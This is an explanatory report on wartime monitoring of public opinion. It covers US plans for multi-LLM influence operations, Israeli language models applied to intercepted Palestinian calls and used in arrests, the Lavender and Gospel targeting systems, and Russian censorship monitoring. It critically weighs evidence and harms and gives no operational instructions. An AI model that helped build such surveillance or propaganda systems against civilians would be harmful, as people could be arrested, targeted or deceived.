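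The survey nevertheless recorded some of the bombing's effects. Dell and Querubin found in the surviving responses that people in hamlets just below a rounding line reported more Viet Cong terrorism and rated local officials and the police as less effective at providing security. The sample near the lines was small. Wartime analysts could not have made this comparison because they did not have the unrounded scores. They could have compared bombed hamlets with unbombed ones, but would have struggled to tell whether bombing had made a hamlet less safe or planners had bombed it because it was unsafe.

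### The Human Terrain System

In 2007 the US Army began sending teams that included social scientists to work with combat units in Afghanistan and Iraq. The programme, called the Human Terrain System, was meant to help commanders understand the people around them. Team members interviewed residents about matters such as local leaders, disputes and grievances, then advised the brigade they were attached to. Supporters hoped that better advice would lead commanders to use less force.

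Interviews of this kind can reveal much more than a sentiment score. Where a score might show that people in a valley are angry, an interviewer could learn that soldiers had blocked an irrigation channel, and the commander could then have it cleared. But an account of who controls the valley, who is feuding with whom and who resents the government is also useful to an officer looking for suspects. Removing names offers little protection if everyone knows which elder speaks for which village.

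In 2009, a commission of the American Anthropological Association reported that the programme could not be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology. The commission objected that military missions determined the research, that no outside body reviewed it, and that the teams worked in a war zone where people might feel unable to refuse an interview. These objections would hold even if no interview had ever led to an attack.

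The programme's manager denied that it supported targeting. The denial may well have been accurate about the teams' instructions, but the teams did not control what other officers did with their advice. An anthropologist who promised not to pick targets would find it much harder to promise that nobody else in the brigade would use a report on local loyalties to pick them. To prevent that, the army would have needed to keep the teams' notes from the intelligence staff, which would also have made the notes less useful for planning operations.

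The commission's finding concerns professional ethics. It does not show how much harm the programme did, or whether it saved lives, led to more deaths or made little difference. Commanders' praise for their own advisers is weak evidence of the programme's effect, which would have to be tested by comparing similar units with and without teams.

### Premise Data

Premise Data, a San Francisco company, pays people around the world small sums to do tasks on their phones, such as answering survey questions or photographing shops. Its customers have included development organisations, which can use the answers to track food prices or access to health care. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Premise had also pitched its services to US special operations forces in Afghanistan.

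The 2019 pitch included measuring the effect of US information operations, mapping places such as mosques and banks, and collecting data on mobile and Wi-Fi signals. The first is a form of sentiment monitoring. The other two describe physical surroundings, but an analyst could combine a map of mosques with survey answers to link opinions to a religious community.

Premise's chief executive replied that gathering openly available information of this kind was not intelligence work. A photograph of a public building is no secret, but the person who takes it may not know that the customer is a foreign army, and an armed group that catches them may not care how the company classifies the task. The document shows what Premise was willing to offer, but because it is a pitch and not proof of a contract, it does not establish that special operations forces carried out all of it.

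In February 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian military raised a similar suspicion, accusing Russia of using the Premise app to gather information for attacks. The company denied it. The accusation came in the first days of the invasion and is weak evidence of what Russia was doing, but it could still endanger anyone with the app on their phone. Their safety, like that of the Red Crescent workers in Syria, depended partly on what armed men believed about their data.

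App surveys have one clear advantage over intercepted calls, because respondents choose to answer. But their consent is meaningful only if they know roughly who will receive their answers and why. For example, a person who agrees to report the price of flour for an aid project has not consented to helping an army assess its propaganda.

### AI for influence campaigns

US special operations forces have wanted AI for propaganda for some time. The Cipher Brief quotes General Richard Clarke, a former head of US Special Operations Command, as telling an industry conference that his forces would have AI tools "specifically for information operations". The command's 2025 document, which Biddle obtained, describes in much more detail what such tools might do. It is part of a list of technology the command hopes to buy within five to seven years.

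The document calls for a system of several LLMs with specialised roles that would "increase the scale of influence operations", on the grounds that military staff cannot keep up with online discussion. According to a passage quoted in *Military Pursues AI Systems To Suppress Online Dissent Abroad* (Niño, 2025), the software would "scrape the information environment, analyze the situation and respond" with messages that suit the command's objectives.

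Under this design, monitoring and propaganda would become parts of one automated process. In the earlier night raids example, an officer who saw a district turn red had to decide whether to stop the raids, look for suspects or try to change the public mood. If the software were built only to respond with messages, that choice would already be settled. It might detect that residents were furious about the raids and immediately start posting arguments for the raids, without anyone considering whether to stop them. The command's spokesperson promised human oversight, but a person who approves each message may not ask whether a message is the right response.

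The document also includes a request for a way to "access profiles, networks, and systems" belonging to people who try to counter or discredit the command's messages. This would require information about individuals, which propaganda normally does not. Those people would include a journalist who correctly pointed out that a message was false. Access to "systems" may mean hacking, although the passage does not say so explicitly.

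Biddle (2025) reports in The Intercept that the command has also requested simulations, so that it can test campaigns on software replicas of individuals and groups, and eventually on "comprehensive models of entire societies". Planners could then try a message on a simulated town before sending it out.

Such a model would have the same gaps as the data used to build it. It might also be least accurate when planners needed it most, because people's reactions to a bombardment or an occupation can differ greatly from anything they posted in peacetime.

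It is uncertain whether AI propaganda changes many minds. Biddle cites a 2024 experiment in which text from language models was nearly as persuasive to Americans as real covert propaganda from foreign governments. That year, OpenAI reported that Iranian, Chinese and Russian groups had used its tools in influence campaigns, none of them particularly successful. Current models write far better, but a persuasive message still has to reach people and compete with what they see around them. Residents whose homes soldiers raid every week are probably hard to convince of the soldiers' good intentions. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they affect public opinion.

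Special operations leaders also worry about other countries' use of the technology. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports that one of them warned in August 2026 that deception with AI could endanger future operations and make a large war more likely. Officials expect AI to make an already confusing information environment worse. Fake posts from foreign governments would distort sentiment maps, as an army's own fake posts can.

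*Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (Vincent, 2026) describes the command's October 2026 agreement for a prototype to support joint military campaigns, made as the command speeds up its adoption of the most advanced models. The prototype's stated purpose is broader than propaganda, so the deal is not evidence that the command has acquired the influence system it asked for in 2025.

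## How has Israel used language models on Arabic communications?

Most public knowledge of Israel's use of language models on Arabic communications comes from two investigations published in the spring of 2025. *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), published in the Guardian in March, describes the language models that Unit 8200 applies to intercepted conversations. The +972 Magazine article on those models comes from the same joint investigation, so it is not independent corroboration. *Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* (Frenkel and Odenheimer, 2025), published in the New York Times in April, describes a chatbot used to gauge Lebanese reactions to the killing of Hassan Nasrallah.

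| Reported use | Who described it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that gauges public reaction in Lebanon | Three Israeli officers, to Frenkel and Odenheimer | In use in September 2024 |
| Smaller models that find West Bank Palestinians who express anger or a wish to attack | Two anonymous sources, to +972 Magazine | In use by March 2025 |
| Large model that answers questions about individuals | Three Israeli security sources, to +972 Magazine, and one officer in a public lecture | In training in late 2024, deployment unconfirmed |

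Insiders are well placed to describe a secret system, but they may overstate what it can do, out of pride or alarm. The military has published no error rates for any of these models.

### The chatbot and the killing of Nasrallah

After Israel killed Nasrallah in an air strike on Beirut on 27 September 2024, its officers wanted to know how much pressure there would be for a counterstrike. According to Frenkel and Odenheimer, the chatbot analysed reactions in Arabic and distinguished between Lebanese dialects to gauge public feeling in Lebanon.

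Dialect is a clue to where a writer grew up, so it could help show whether anger is widespread or confined to areas where Hezbollah is strong. But it is a rough clue, since the best program in the dialect test described earlier was right only 65% of the time.

Such an estimate can protect people, because an army that expects retaliation can prepare its air defences and warn its civilians. It can also help an army judge how much further it can escalate. It is unclear from the officers' account whether the estimate was accurate or changed any decision. Lebanese opinion was only one influence on what happened next. Four days after the killing, Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel, which even a perfect measure of Lebanese opinion would have been unlikely to predict.

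The officers said the chatbot sometimes failed to recognise modern slang and English words written in Arabic letters, so colleagues who knew the dialects had to correct its work. Younger people probably use more of these words, in which case the mistakes would have distorted the estimate of their views most. Analysts used the same tool to search for weapons as well as to measure opinion, and the officers said it returned photographs of pipes when it should have found guns.

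### Anger and arrests in the West Bank

In the West Bank, the army uses its smaller models to look for individuals. One source told +972 Magazine about a model that finds Palestinians whose words indicate "troublemaking". The source added that the army had used language models to predict who might throw stones during operations to "demonstrate presence", in which soldiers raid a town and go door to door, arresting people and intimidating residents.

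The stone-throwing forecast resembles the earlier example of the night raids. The army expects an operation to make people angry, and the software estimates which of them will react. A commander could call off the operation because of the same forecast, but no such use has been reported.

Once the models have flagged people, a commander can select suspects for arrest from a list for each town or village. These lists keep growing as the army collects more conversations. One source said that sometimes a division commander "wants 100 arrests per month". If some arrests are made to meet such a target, more accurate software would change who goes to prison without changing the number of prisoners. The intelligence sources considered the scale of the arrests more pressing than the models' accuracy.

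Translation errors may matter more in the West Bank than they did in Lebanon, where officers who knew the dialects corrected the chatbot's work. West Bank commanders can bypass such specialists, and they can also order arrests.

Several sources said that a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, under which Israel holds people without charge or trial for six-month terms that it can keep renewing. The evidence is secret, so a detainee has little chance to explain that a program misinterpreted a remark.

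The sources said that language models and mass surveillance significantly increased the frequency of arrests. This is plausible, but they gave no figures, and the army also stepped up its raids in the West Bank after October 2023, which would have led to more arrests even without new software. People who work inside the system can see that it makes suspects easier to find, but they can't easily tell how many of them the army would have arrested anyway.

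There is credible testimony that the army used tools to pick out individuals who expressed anger, and that these tools contributed to arrests. No published account documents a specific case in which a model labelled a person's message as angry and the person was then jailed as a result. The reported tools started with individual records, and no source describes the army starting with an aggregate, such as a hostility score for a town, and working down to names.

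Sometimes the army chose the person first and looked for a justification afterwards. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a second joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, quotes an intelligence officer who had recently served in the West Bank. The officer said that when the army needs to arrest someone without a good enough reason, its store of intercepted material "is where they find the excuse". In such a case, a sentiment label would help justify an arrest the army had already decided to make.

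### The model trained on intercepted conversations

Unit 8200 wanted a larger model because the ones it could get in 2022 and 2023 handled formal written Arabic but not the spoken dialects. OpenAI also refused to let the unit run OpenAI's model on an internal system. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, the officer who said he led the project, told a conference in Tel Aviv that the unit had tried to collect all the Arabic data Israel had ever had, and that the program was based "on the dialects that hate us". After October 2023, specialists from technology companies joined the project as reservists.

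According to one source, the training data contained 100 billion words, which the army obtained partly through surveillance of Palestinians. If all of it were speech, that would be about 11 million hours at 150 words a minute. Most of the speakers may not have been suspects. Another source said that a call telling a friend you are waiting outside the school has no intelligence value but is "gold" for training because it shows how people really speak.

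The model's main reported purpose is to answer questions about specific people. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project during reserve duty, said an officer could use such a chatbot to find out whether two people had ever met. He said language models can also help generate lists of suspects for arrest, but warned that the models' answers often make no sense. A false answer about a meeting would be especially dangerous where evidence is secret, because the two people would not know they had to deny it.

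An intelligence source who had followed the work described uses that have little to do with preventing attacks. "I can track human rights activists," the source said, and also mentioned monitoring Palestinian construction in Area C, the part of the West Bank under full Israeli control. The source presented these wider uses as an advantage of the technology, but it is unclear whether the army actually uses language models for them or merely could.

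The two investigations do not establish whether the large model has gone into service. +972 Magazine reported that it was still in training in the second half of 2024 and that its deployment was unclear. Frenkel and Odenheimer describe a chatbot that officers had built on a language model for Arabic dialects and were already using in September 2024. The chatbot may have run on an early version of the same model or on a separate one, but the army has not said which.

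The answer matters less than it did in 2025, because commercial language models have improved enormously and the Israeli army had already bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft. An army that can run a strong general model on intercepted calls may not need to build its own, though it still needs to intercept the calls.

### Millions of calls on Microsoft's cloud

The call archive is better documented than the language models. To investigate the archive, +972 Magazine and its partners interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained leaked internal Microsoft documents.

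Unit 8200 used to keep the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians whom it defined as suspects. Its servers had no room for everyone else's. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who supported giving the unit a separate area on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit then began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Several Israeli sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

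By July 2025, according to the leaked documents, the Israeli military was keeping about 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, enough for some 200 million hours of recorded calls. Other army units also rent space from Microsoft, so the share belonging to Unit 8200 is unknown. One person listening for 2,000 hours a year would need 10,000 years to hear even a tenth of that many hours, so an archive of this size is useful mainly because software can transcribe and search it.

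Because the army stores everyone's calls, not only those of suspects, an officer who becomes interested in someone today can also search for what that person said last month. The officer who spoke of finding an excuse for arrests added that almost nobody in the occupied territories is now "clean" in the eyes of Israeli intelligence.

Unit 8200 also developed a system called "noisy message", which collects Palestinians' text messages and rates how dangerous each one is. It resembles sentiment analysis, except that the label is meant to describe a threat instead of a mood. The sources do not explain how the system calculates the ratings or how often they are wrong.

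The military told the journalists that its agreements with companies are legally supervised and that it follows international law "with the aim of countering terrorism". After publication, it denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data. The leaked documents describe daily contact between the company's engineers and the unit, which is hard to reconcile with that denial. Microsoft acknowledged a commercial relationship with Unit 8200 but said the relationship had concerned cybersecurity and that the company had not known of any surveillance of civilians. It later stopped providing some services to the unit.

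*Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) summarises a November 2026 Guardian report based on leaked documents. According to the report, soon after the invasion of Gaza began in 2023, the Israeli military also uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to a commercial cloud and told Amazon that it wanted to use the company's face recognition service on them. Face recognition does not measure opinion, but if the military linked the photographs to phone numbers, a soldier who scanned someone's face at a checkpoint could find out what that person had been saying.

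### Did public mood influence air strikes?

Three Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that Unit 8200 had used the cloud archive of intercepted communications to help the army plan air strikes in Gaza. For the 2026 documentary *NAZA*, Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor interviewed 24 Israeli military and intelligence personnel on camera. The title is a military term for the number of civilians whom officers expect a strike to kill. According to Al-Monitor's *In their words* (2026), the interviewees describe how the army combined mass surveillance of Gaza with AI to identify people to kill.

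Mushtaha (2026), in *The moment a human life becomes ‘collateral damage’*, recounts the testimony of a soldier who listened to a man talking to his wife in bed, with a baby crying and a television on, and then gave permission to drop the bomb. The strike went ahead even though surveillance had given the soldier detailed knowledge of the civilians in the home, which is the information that protective systems are supposed to provide.

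Lavender, the best-known of Israel's AI targeting tools, gives each resident of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. It does not measure sentiment. Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses positive unlabeled learning, which finds characteristics shared by people the military already suspects and searches for them in everyone else. These might include social connections, membership of a chat group with a suspected militant, or frequent changes of phone or address. Officers then choose the score above which a person can become a target.

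The first report on Lavender was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). According to +972 Magazine, the program marked tens of thousands of people, and the army knew that about 10% of its results were wrong. At that rate, a list of 30,000 names would include 3,000 people marked by mistake, not counting relatives killed in strikes on their homes. The military describes such a tool only as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. None of the characteristics Lavender is known to use is an opinion, but outsiders cannot rule out that its data include information about people's opinions because they have no access to it.

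Public mood does come up in accounts of the Gospel, another targeting system, which produces lists of buildings to attack. Human Rights Watch cites current and former intelligence analysts who told journalists about "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacks to shock residents into putting pressure on Hamas. On this account, the army chose some strikes for their expected effect on public feeling, but nobody has reported that it used sentiment data to select these targets or to check whether the strikes had that effect.

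The army used a map of population movement, rather than sentiment, to guide attacks. In October 2023, officers in Beersheba showed journalists the map, which divided Gaza into 620 blocks coloured by how many residents had left. The data came from more than a million mobile phones. Officers said the map influenced what the army could do in each block and which weapons it used. Such a map could keep heavy weapons away from crowded streets. But phone location is imprecise, and many phones had no power after Israel cut off electricity, so a block could look empty while families were still in it.

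Group data can leak. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appears to be data from that map's system in the source code of a public military website. For each block, the data contained population figures, a running total of attacks, and the surnames of the largest extended families.

None of these sources reports that the army chose an air strike target because an area's residents were angry or because a person had expressed anger. It may still have happened, since the programmes are secret. But the many insiders who have talked about how the army chose its targets in Gaza describe a search for suspected militants and the places where they could be found.

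### The security case

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and allied groups killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. NZ Herald reports that some supporters of Israel's military AI consider it essential to the country's survival. Several sources insisted to +972 Magazine that the cloud archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. One officer found it reassuring that the system detects when someone says, "I want to become a martyr."

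Preventing even a few attacks would be a serious benefit, but the sources did not say how many the archive had prevented or how many people the army detained for each attack prevented. Someone who talks about martyrdom deserves closer attention than someone who is only angry, but as discussed earlier, very few people who state a violent intention act on it.

Sariel expanded surveillance in response to a series of stabbings in 2015 by Palestinians with no record of militancy. His solution, according to an officer who served under him, was "tracking everyone, all the time". But Sariel also wrote that attackers sometimes do not know even a day in advance that they will attack. In those cases, no messages would contain a plan for a language model to find. At most, it could detect anger, which a great many people who will never hurt anyone also feel.

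The attack of 7 October is ambiguous evidence that Israel needed to collect more communications. Israel had already been monitoring Gaza's phone networks for years. The New York Times reported in late 2023 that Israeli officials had also obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack more than a year earlier, but had judged it too ambitious for the group to carry out. Better software might have connected that plan to other warnings. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told +972 Magazine that a language model could help an analyst detect threats that people miss, but that it also risks drawing false connections.

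The security case for surveillance is strongest when the army has some reason to suspect the people it monitors, and Unit 8200 could already monitor such people before it moved to the cloud. The army has released nothing that would help show whether storing the calls of millions of others prevented additional attacks.

### The coordination centre for Gaza

In October 2025, US Central Command set up the Civil-Military Coordination Center in Kiryat Gat, about 20 km north of Gaza, to support the US plan for the territory after a ceasefire. Two American companies that could in principle monitor Gaza residents' communications soon had some connection with the center, according to *In new peace, US firms will help Israel spy on and target Gazans*, a November 2025 +972 article republished by Responsible Statecraft.

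The first company is Palantir. A seating chart at the centre listed a representative for Maven, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, drone footage, intercepted communications and internet data for military commanders. US forces have used Maven to guide air strikes in Yemen, Syria and Iraq. Who Profits, a research group that tracks companies' involvement in the occupation, also reports that Palantir software was visible on a screen at the centre that November.

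Dataminr, whose name appeared in presentations there, scans social media and alerts its customers to events and threats. Neither company answered the journalist's questions. The journalist warns that their products will help Israel watch and target Gazans, but infers this from what the products can do and from the long history of US intelligence sharing with Israel.

Three diplomatic sources later told Drop Site News that Palantir had a permanent desk at the centre and that its software tracked aid deliveries (*Palantir's AI Is Already Playing a Major Role in Tracking Gaza Aid*, 2026). By August 2026, staff of the contractor Barbaricum were operating the platform, according to Intelligence Online's *Barbaricum, les petites mains de Palantir pour épauler le renseignement sur Gaza* (2026). That article calls the site a joint US-Israeli military intelligence centre, a rather different description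 from civil-military coordination.

None of these reports describes anyone at the centre measuring public mood. Tracking aid requires data on lorries, warehouses and camps, not opinions. Dataminr would be a more natural tool for monitoring sentiment because it already scans public posts. Los Angeles police used it in March 2025 to flag pro-Palestinian speech, so it can search for opinions as well as events such as explosions. It is not known whether anyone has used it that way on Gaza.

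Israel has also asked Gazans directly about their needs, with no reported use of AI. In September 2026 COGAT, the Israeli defence body that oversees civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories, ran an online survey about the coming winter. *COGAT poll* (Halevi, 2026) reports that more than 80% of participants said Gaza needed new tents, and that COGAT announced it would let tents in. An online survey misses people with no electricity or internet connection, who may need tents most, and aid agencies could have identified the shortage without a poll. But the participants chose to answer, and COGAT could learn what they needed without intercepting their calls.

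## How have other governments at war monitored opinion?

Russia is the best-documented case outside the United States and Israel, because hackers have stolen files from its censorship agency and from a contractor for its security service. Court rulings and UN monitors show what happened to people in Russian-occupied Crimea. Much less is publicly known about Ukraine, Iran and Myanmar, particularly about software.

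| Case | What was collected | Did software judge attitudes? | Who received the results | What happened to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's censorship agency, 2020–22 | Public posts, comments and news | A commercial tool scored tone, while the agency's own tools mostly matched keywords | Prosecutors, police, presidential administration | Deleted posts, prosecutions, some arrests |
| Russia's youth agency, 2024–26 | Social media accounts | Unknown | Prosecutors | Fines, criminal cases, "preventive measures" |
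| Occupied Crimea, 2022–26 | Posts, likes, contents of phones | Unknown | Police and courts | Mostly administrative penalties, some prison terms |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Russian propaganda, residents' posts | Unknown in criminal cases | Government, public, courts | Convictions, often with suspended sentences |
| Iran, 2026 | Faces, internet traffic | No evidence | Security services | A violent crackdown, in which the software's role is unconfirmed |
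| Myanmar, since 2021 | Posts, phones, tips from informers | No evidence | Police and soldiers | Arrests and prison terms |

### The Russian censor's mood reports

In November 2022, Belarusian hackers called the Cyberpartisans said they had copied more than two terabytes of files from the General Radio Frequency Centre, a branch of the Russian censorship agency Roskomnadzor. The centre confirmed the attack but denied that the hackers had obtained classified information. The news outlets that described the files in similar terms all relied on the same archive, so an earlier leak from Roskomnadzor's office in Bashkortostan is better corroboration. According to Meduza's *The hunt for antimilitarism* (2022), monitoring there always began with the number of negative publications about Vladimir Putin, followed by a fixed list of "destabilizing topics".

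IStories' *Inside the Censorship Machine* (2023) reproduces the centre's list of 101 monitored topics. Eleven are called "sentiments", one each for the whole country, Moscow, Crimea and eight federal districts. Others cover criticism of schools, health care and living standards, and four cover regions of Ukraine that Russia had occupied.

Some of this information could have helped residents. IStories' *How Roskomnadzor Protects Putin's Power* (2023) describes one report on people in Chelyabinsk who complained about smog and blamed the city authorities. But the same series of reports listed upcoming protests and the "measures taken" to quell them.

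The centre shared its findings through a secure messaging app. By July 2022 the app had nearly 1,000 users, including staff of the Prosecutor General's Office, the Interior Ministry, the National Guard and the president's office, according to Meduza's *A ‘Wild Boar’ trained by Yandex* (2023). In a chat called "Protest Moods", employees posted daily reports based on 546 national and 3,000 regional accounts. Each report ended by listing planned protests, with links to information about them, which employees also forwarded to prosecutors. An officer reading about a region's mood could therefore get leads to particular people without requesting the underlying records.

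For much of its work, the centre used keyword searches, and employees checked the results. It also paid for Brand Analytics, a commercial tool that companies use to track what customers think of them. *Inside Russia's internet monitoring* (Litavrin and Frenkel, 2023) describes thousands of resulting spreadsheets, which contained the full text of posts, ratings of their tone and aggression, and the author's name, location and age as given in the profile. The centre used the tool to analyse protest sentiment every day, nationally and by region, so its aggregate figures came from data that identified individuals.

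The centre's own neural networks were much less useful for politics. An internal presentation from January 2022 gives the share of automatic flags that a human confirmed:

| Topic | Neural network | Keyword lists |
|---|---|---|
| Child pornography | 79% | 34% |
| Drugs | 72% | 78% |
| Suicide | 60% | 50% |
| Right Sector, a Ukrainian nationalist group | 20% | 30% |
| Islamic State | 14% | 27% |

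For the last two topics, at least 70% of the flags were wrong with either method. IStories found no sign that the networks could yet detect insults to the president or calls to overthrow the government. People did most of this work. One analyst reported processing at least 100 suspected violations a day and entering at least 40 more by hand.

The centre also planned a system called Vepr ("wild boar") to forecast unrest. A machine learning specialist who advised the centre told IStories that a coin toss would probably be more accurate, and that several hundred poorly paid moderators would be cheaper than the planned censorship software. Another company, Kribrum, told the centre in a sales document that it processed 447 million accounts a day and "measures social temperature". The document does not establish what the software could do.

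The mood reports changed with events. Criticism of Putin peaked in the autumn of 2022, when Russia announced a partial mobilisation and the centre found more than 1,000 critical messages a week. The Levada Center's polls also showed falling support at that time.

Censorship made public opinion harder to measure. Meduza reports that in September 2022 the centre cut its reports on Putin from daily to weekly, after Russia had blocked most sources of criticism. By November, employees had rated 74% of media outlets in the occupied part of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region as pro-Russian. The rest were already blocked or expecting to be. An official who saw only the 74% figure could have mistaken the effect of censorship for public support.

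The reports had consequences for the people who wrote the posts. Employees recorded violations on cards that became the basis for prosecution, according to Meduza. Roskomnadzor counted 150,000 social media posts removed in the first ten months of the full-scale war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Russia’s Internet Censor Is Also a Surveillance Machine*, citing the New York Times, reports that some of the critics the agency tracked were later arrested and others fled the country. NeMoscow's *Fear Statistics. Part 2* (2026) counts more than 300 people convicted by Russian courts of spreading "fakes" about the military, but it is not known how many of these cases began with the centre's monitoring.

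### Secret polls and lists of critics

Another Russian agency, the Federal Protective Service, appears to measure public mood without seeking out individuals. It guards senior officials and conducts secret polls for the president. Militarnyi's *Russian State Service Uses Secret Sociological Research and Automated Social Media Monitoring*, which summarises an investigation by the Russian outlet Vyorstka, puts the total at about 500 studies and more than 400,000 respondents a year. Since 2014 the service has also used an automated system to assess the general mood in public channels, chats and comments. It leaves enforcement to the Federal Security Service (FSB).

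Russia's youth agency, Rosmolodezh, tracks young people's opinions both in aggregate and individually. Its planned "Generation Index" will colour regions by the share of young people who believe Russia will win the war: green above 60%, yellow from 40% to 60% and red below 40%. A red score will trigger unspecified "urgent measures", according to official documents described in The Insider's *Kremlin develops youth monitoring system to track views on LGBT issues*. Although the index needs only survey percentages, it could do harm, because a governor who wants to avoid a red score has a reason to silence critics or frighten them into saying that Russia will win.

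The agency also oversees a centre that watches young people's social media accounts. The Moscow Times' *Russia Develops Tech for Monitoring Deviant Behavior* (2021) reported on the centre's software shortly after a student killed six people at a university in Perm. The software's stated purpose then was to track "destructive subcultures". In October 2026 the agency's deputy head said it was monitoring 12.5 million accounts a day and that 6 million of them criticised the war or the army. The Insider's *Russian authorities track 6 million social media profiles critical of the war* (2026) lists much smaller numbers for other categories, such as 1.5 million accounts linked to drugs. Officials presented the system as a way to protect students, but it now mostly finds political dissent. This looks like function creep, although "destructive" was vague enough to include dissent from the start.

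These figures do not mean that half of young Russians oppose the war. The agency searches for content it considers dangerous, one person can have several accounts, and nobody outside the agency knows how it identifies criticism.

The head of the agency said that the centre's work led to about 500 criminal cases and several hundred administrative ones in 2024, and to "preventive measures" against thousands of people. DOXA, an independent Russian outlet, found 48 court rulings from 2025 and early 2026 that relied on the centre's information. In one, a court fined a man 30,000 roubles ($373) for comments criticising the army.

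The FSB wanted a tool closer to the Israeli model that answers questions about individuals. Feoktistov and Koroleva (2026), in *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media*, describe leaked plans for PAUK ("spider"), a large language model chatbot that would search news reports and material from closed sources. Its answers could include a person's date of birth, phone number and car licence plate. The FSB briefings used to test it covered terrorism and local grievances, including a protest about utility prices in Ufa. The contractor stopped work in autumn 2025 without delivering a working system.

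### Occupied Crimea

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and enforces its own laws there. Since 4 March 2022 these have included a ban on "discrediting" the Russian armed forces, a term the law does not define. Ukrainian lawyers analysed 1,529 rulings by courts in Crimea under this ban for the Regional Centre for Human Rights' *Loyalty Under Duress* (2026). About 80% of the cases began with police or other security forces monitoring social media, according to ZMINA's *Yellow-and-blue pillowcases bring people to court* (2026). Some cases were about posts written before Russia seized Crimea, when Ukraine governed it and the ban did not exist.

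The Crimean Human Rights Group recorded at least 517 new cases in 2025. The UN's monitoring mission counted 209 administrative penalties from June to November that year, according to the Mission of the President of Ukraine in Crimea's *The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine publishes a report*. The two counts are similar in size, though they cover different periods and probably overlap.

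None of these sources identifies the software that the police used, if they used any. Roskomnadzor's centre compiled reports on sentiment in Crimea and monitored some residents' accounts in occupied Ukraine, but no published document connects its work to these rulings. People clearly did much of the detection themselves. A Telegram channel called "Crimean SMERSH" published the personal data of 135 people whom the authorities then prosecuted. An elderly woman was penalised for selling pillowcases in yellow and blue, the colours of the Ukrainian flag, after customers bought some and reported her to the police.

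The town of Armiansk, near the crossings from mainland Ukraine, accounts for 495 of the 1,529 rulings, almost a third. Phone searches at the crossings may explain the number, since the UN mission says the authorities use information from people's mobile phones. Some hearings lasted less than a minute, and people appealed only 73 of the rulings.

Some penalties are much harsher than a fine. In October 2026 the FSB detained a man over Telegram comments on a charge carrying up to five years in prison, according to ZMINA's *FSB detains Sevastopol resident over Telegram comments* (2026). According to Interfax-Ukraine, the UN mission also found that Russia had forcibly transferred or deported people from occupied territory, particularly those it considered disloyal.

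Olha Skrypnyk, who chairs the board of the Crimean Human Rights Group, sees the steady flow of cases as evidence that residents are still resisting. That may be true, but the number of cases is a poor measure of opinion because it depends on how hard the police look as well as on how many people speak out.

### Ukraine, Iran and Myanmar

Ukraine's defensive monitoring mainly studies Russian propaganda. Its Center for Countering Disinformation, which the government set up in 2021, tracks false stories and publishes warnings about them. Analysts can do much of this without collecting data on Ukrainian civilians, because the texts come from Russian officials, media and propaganda channels. But to find out whether a false story is spreading, they also have to look at who repeats it.

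In March 2022 Ukraine made it a crime to justify or deny Russia's aggression, and courts have convicted people for social media posts, often with suspended sentences. An invaded country has a stronger reason to restrict such speech than the invader has to forbid criticism of the invasion. But the law means that a system built to warn people about propaganda could also supply names to prosecutors. It is not publicly known how much software contributes to these cases.

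The evidence from Iran is more about face recognition than about monitoring opinion. The authorities violently suppressed protests in January 2026, shortly before the war with the United States and Israel began. *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, a report by the security company Recorded Future, notes an absence of newly documented AI tools in that crackdown. It says the authorities very likely used FindFace, a Russian face recognition program that has been in Iran since 2019, according to leaked company records. FindFace can also map a person's relationships. Identifying people at a protest suggests what they think, even without any analysis of sentiment.

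Iran also cut off the internet for 88 days from 8 January. The shutdown limits what outsiders know, and it would have deprived the government of most of the posts that sentiment monitoring depends on. Meanwhile, state media broadcast an AI-generated video of a huge pro-government crowd, and other people dismissed photographs of real pro-government rallies as fake.

A government needs little technology to punish opinion, as Myanmar shows. After seizing power in February 2021, the military made spreading "false news" or causing fear punishable by up to three years in prison. The research group Data for Myanmar has since counted more than a thousand arrests over social media posts. UN experts and journalists have also documented pro-military Telegram channels that published the names and addresses of critics, some of whom were later arrested. Soldiers searched phones at checkpoints. The military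 has bought surveillance equipment, but informers and soldiers reading social media are enough to explain many of these arrests.

### Better models or harsher laws?

Most of the documented harm did not depend on capable AI models. In Crimea, the UN mission recorded 223 cases of "discrediting" the Russian armed forces in 2022, the year the ban on doing so took effect. The neural networks used by Roskomnadzor, Russia's media regulator, still could not find political offences that year. Arrests in Myanmar also followed a change in the law.

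A shortage of suspects does not seem to limit prosecutions in Russia either. Even if all of the youth agency's roughly 500 criminal cases in 2024 had concerned the war, they would amount to fewer than one for every 10,000 critical accounts it reported in 2026. Courts and prosecutors could not handle millions of cases, so officials must choose whom to punish, and more accurate software would give them a better list to choose from.

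Laws against criticism also change how accurate the software needs to be. In the earlier example of a region with a million adults, the list of angry people was far more accurate than the one of people planning violence. If expressing anger is a crime, the list of angry people becomes a fairly reliable list of offenders, and an army no longer needs to predict what anyone will do.

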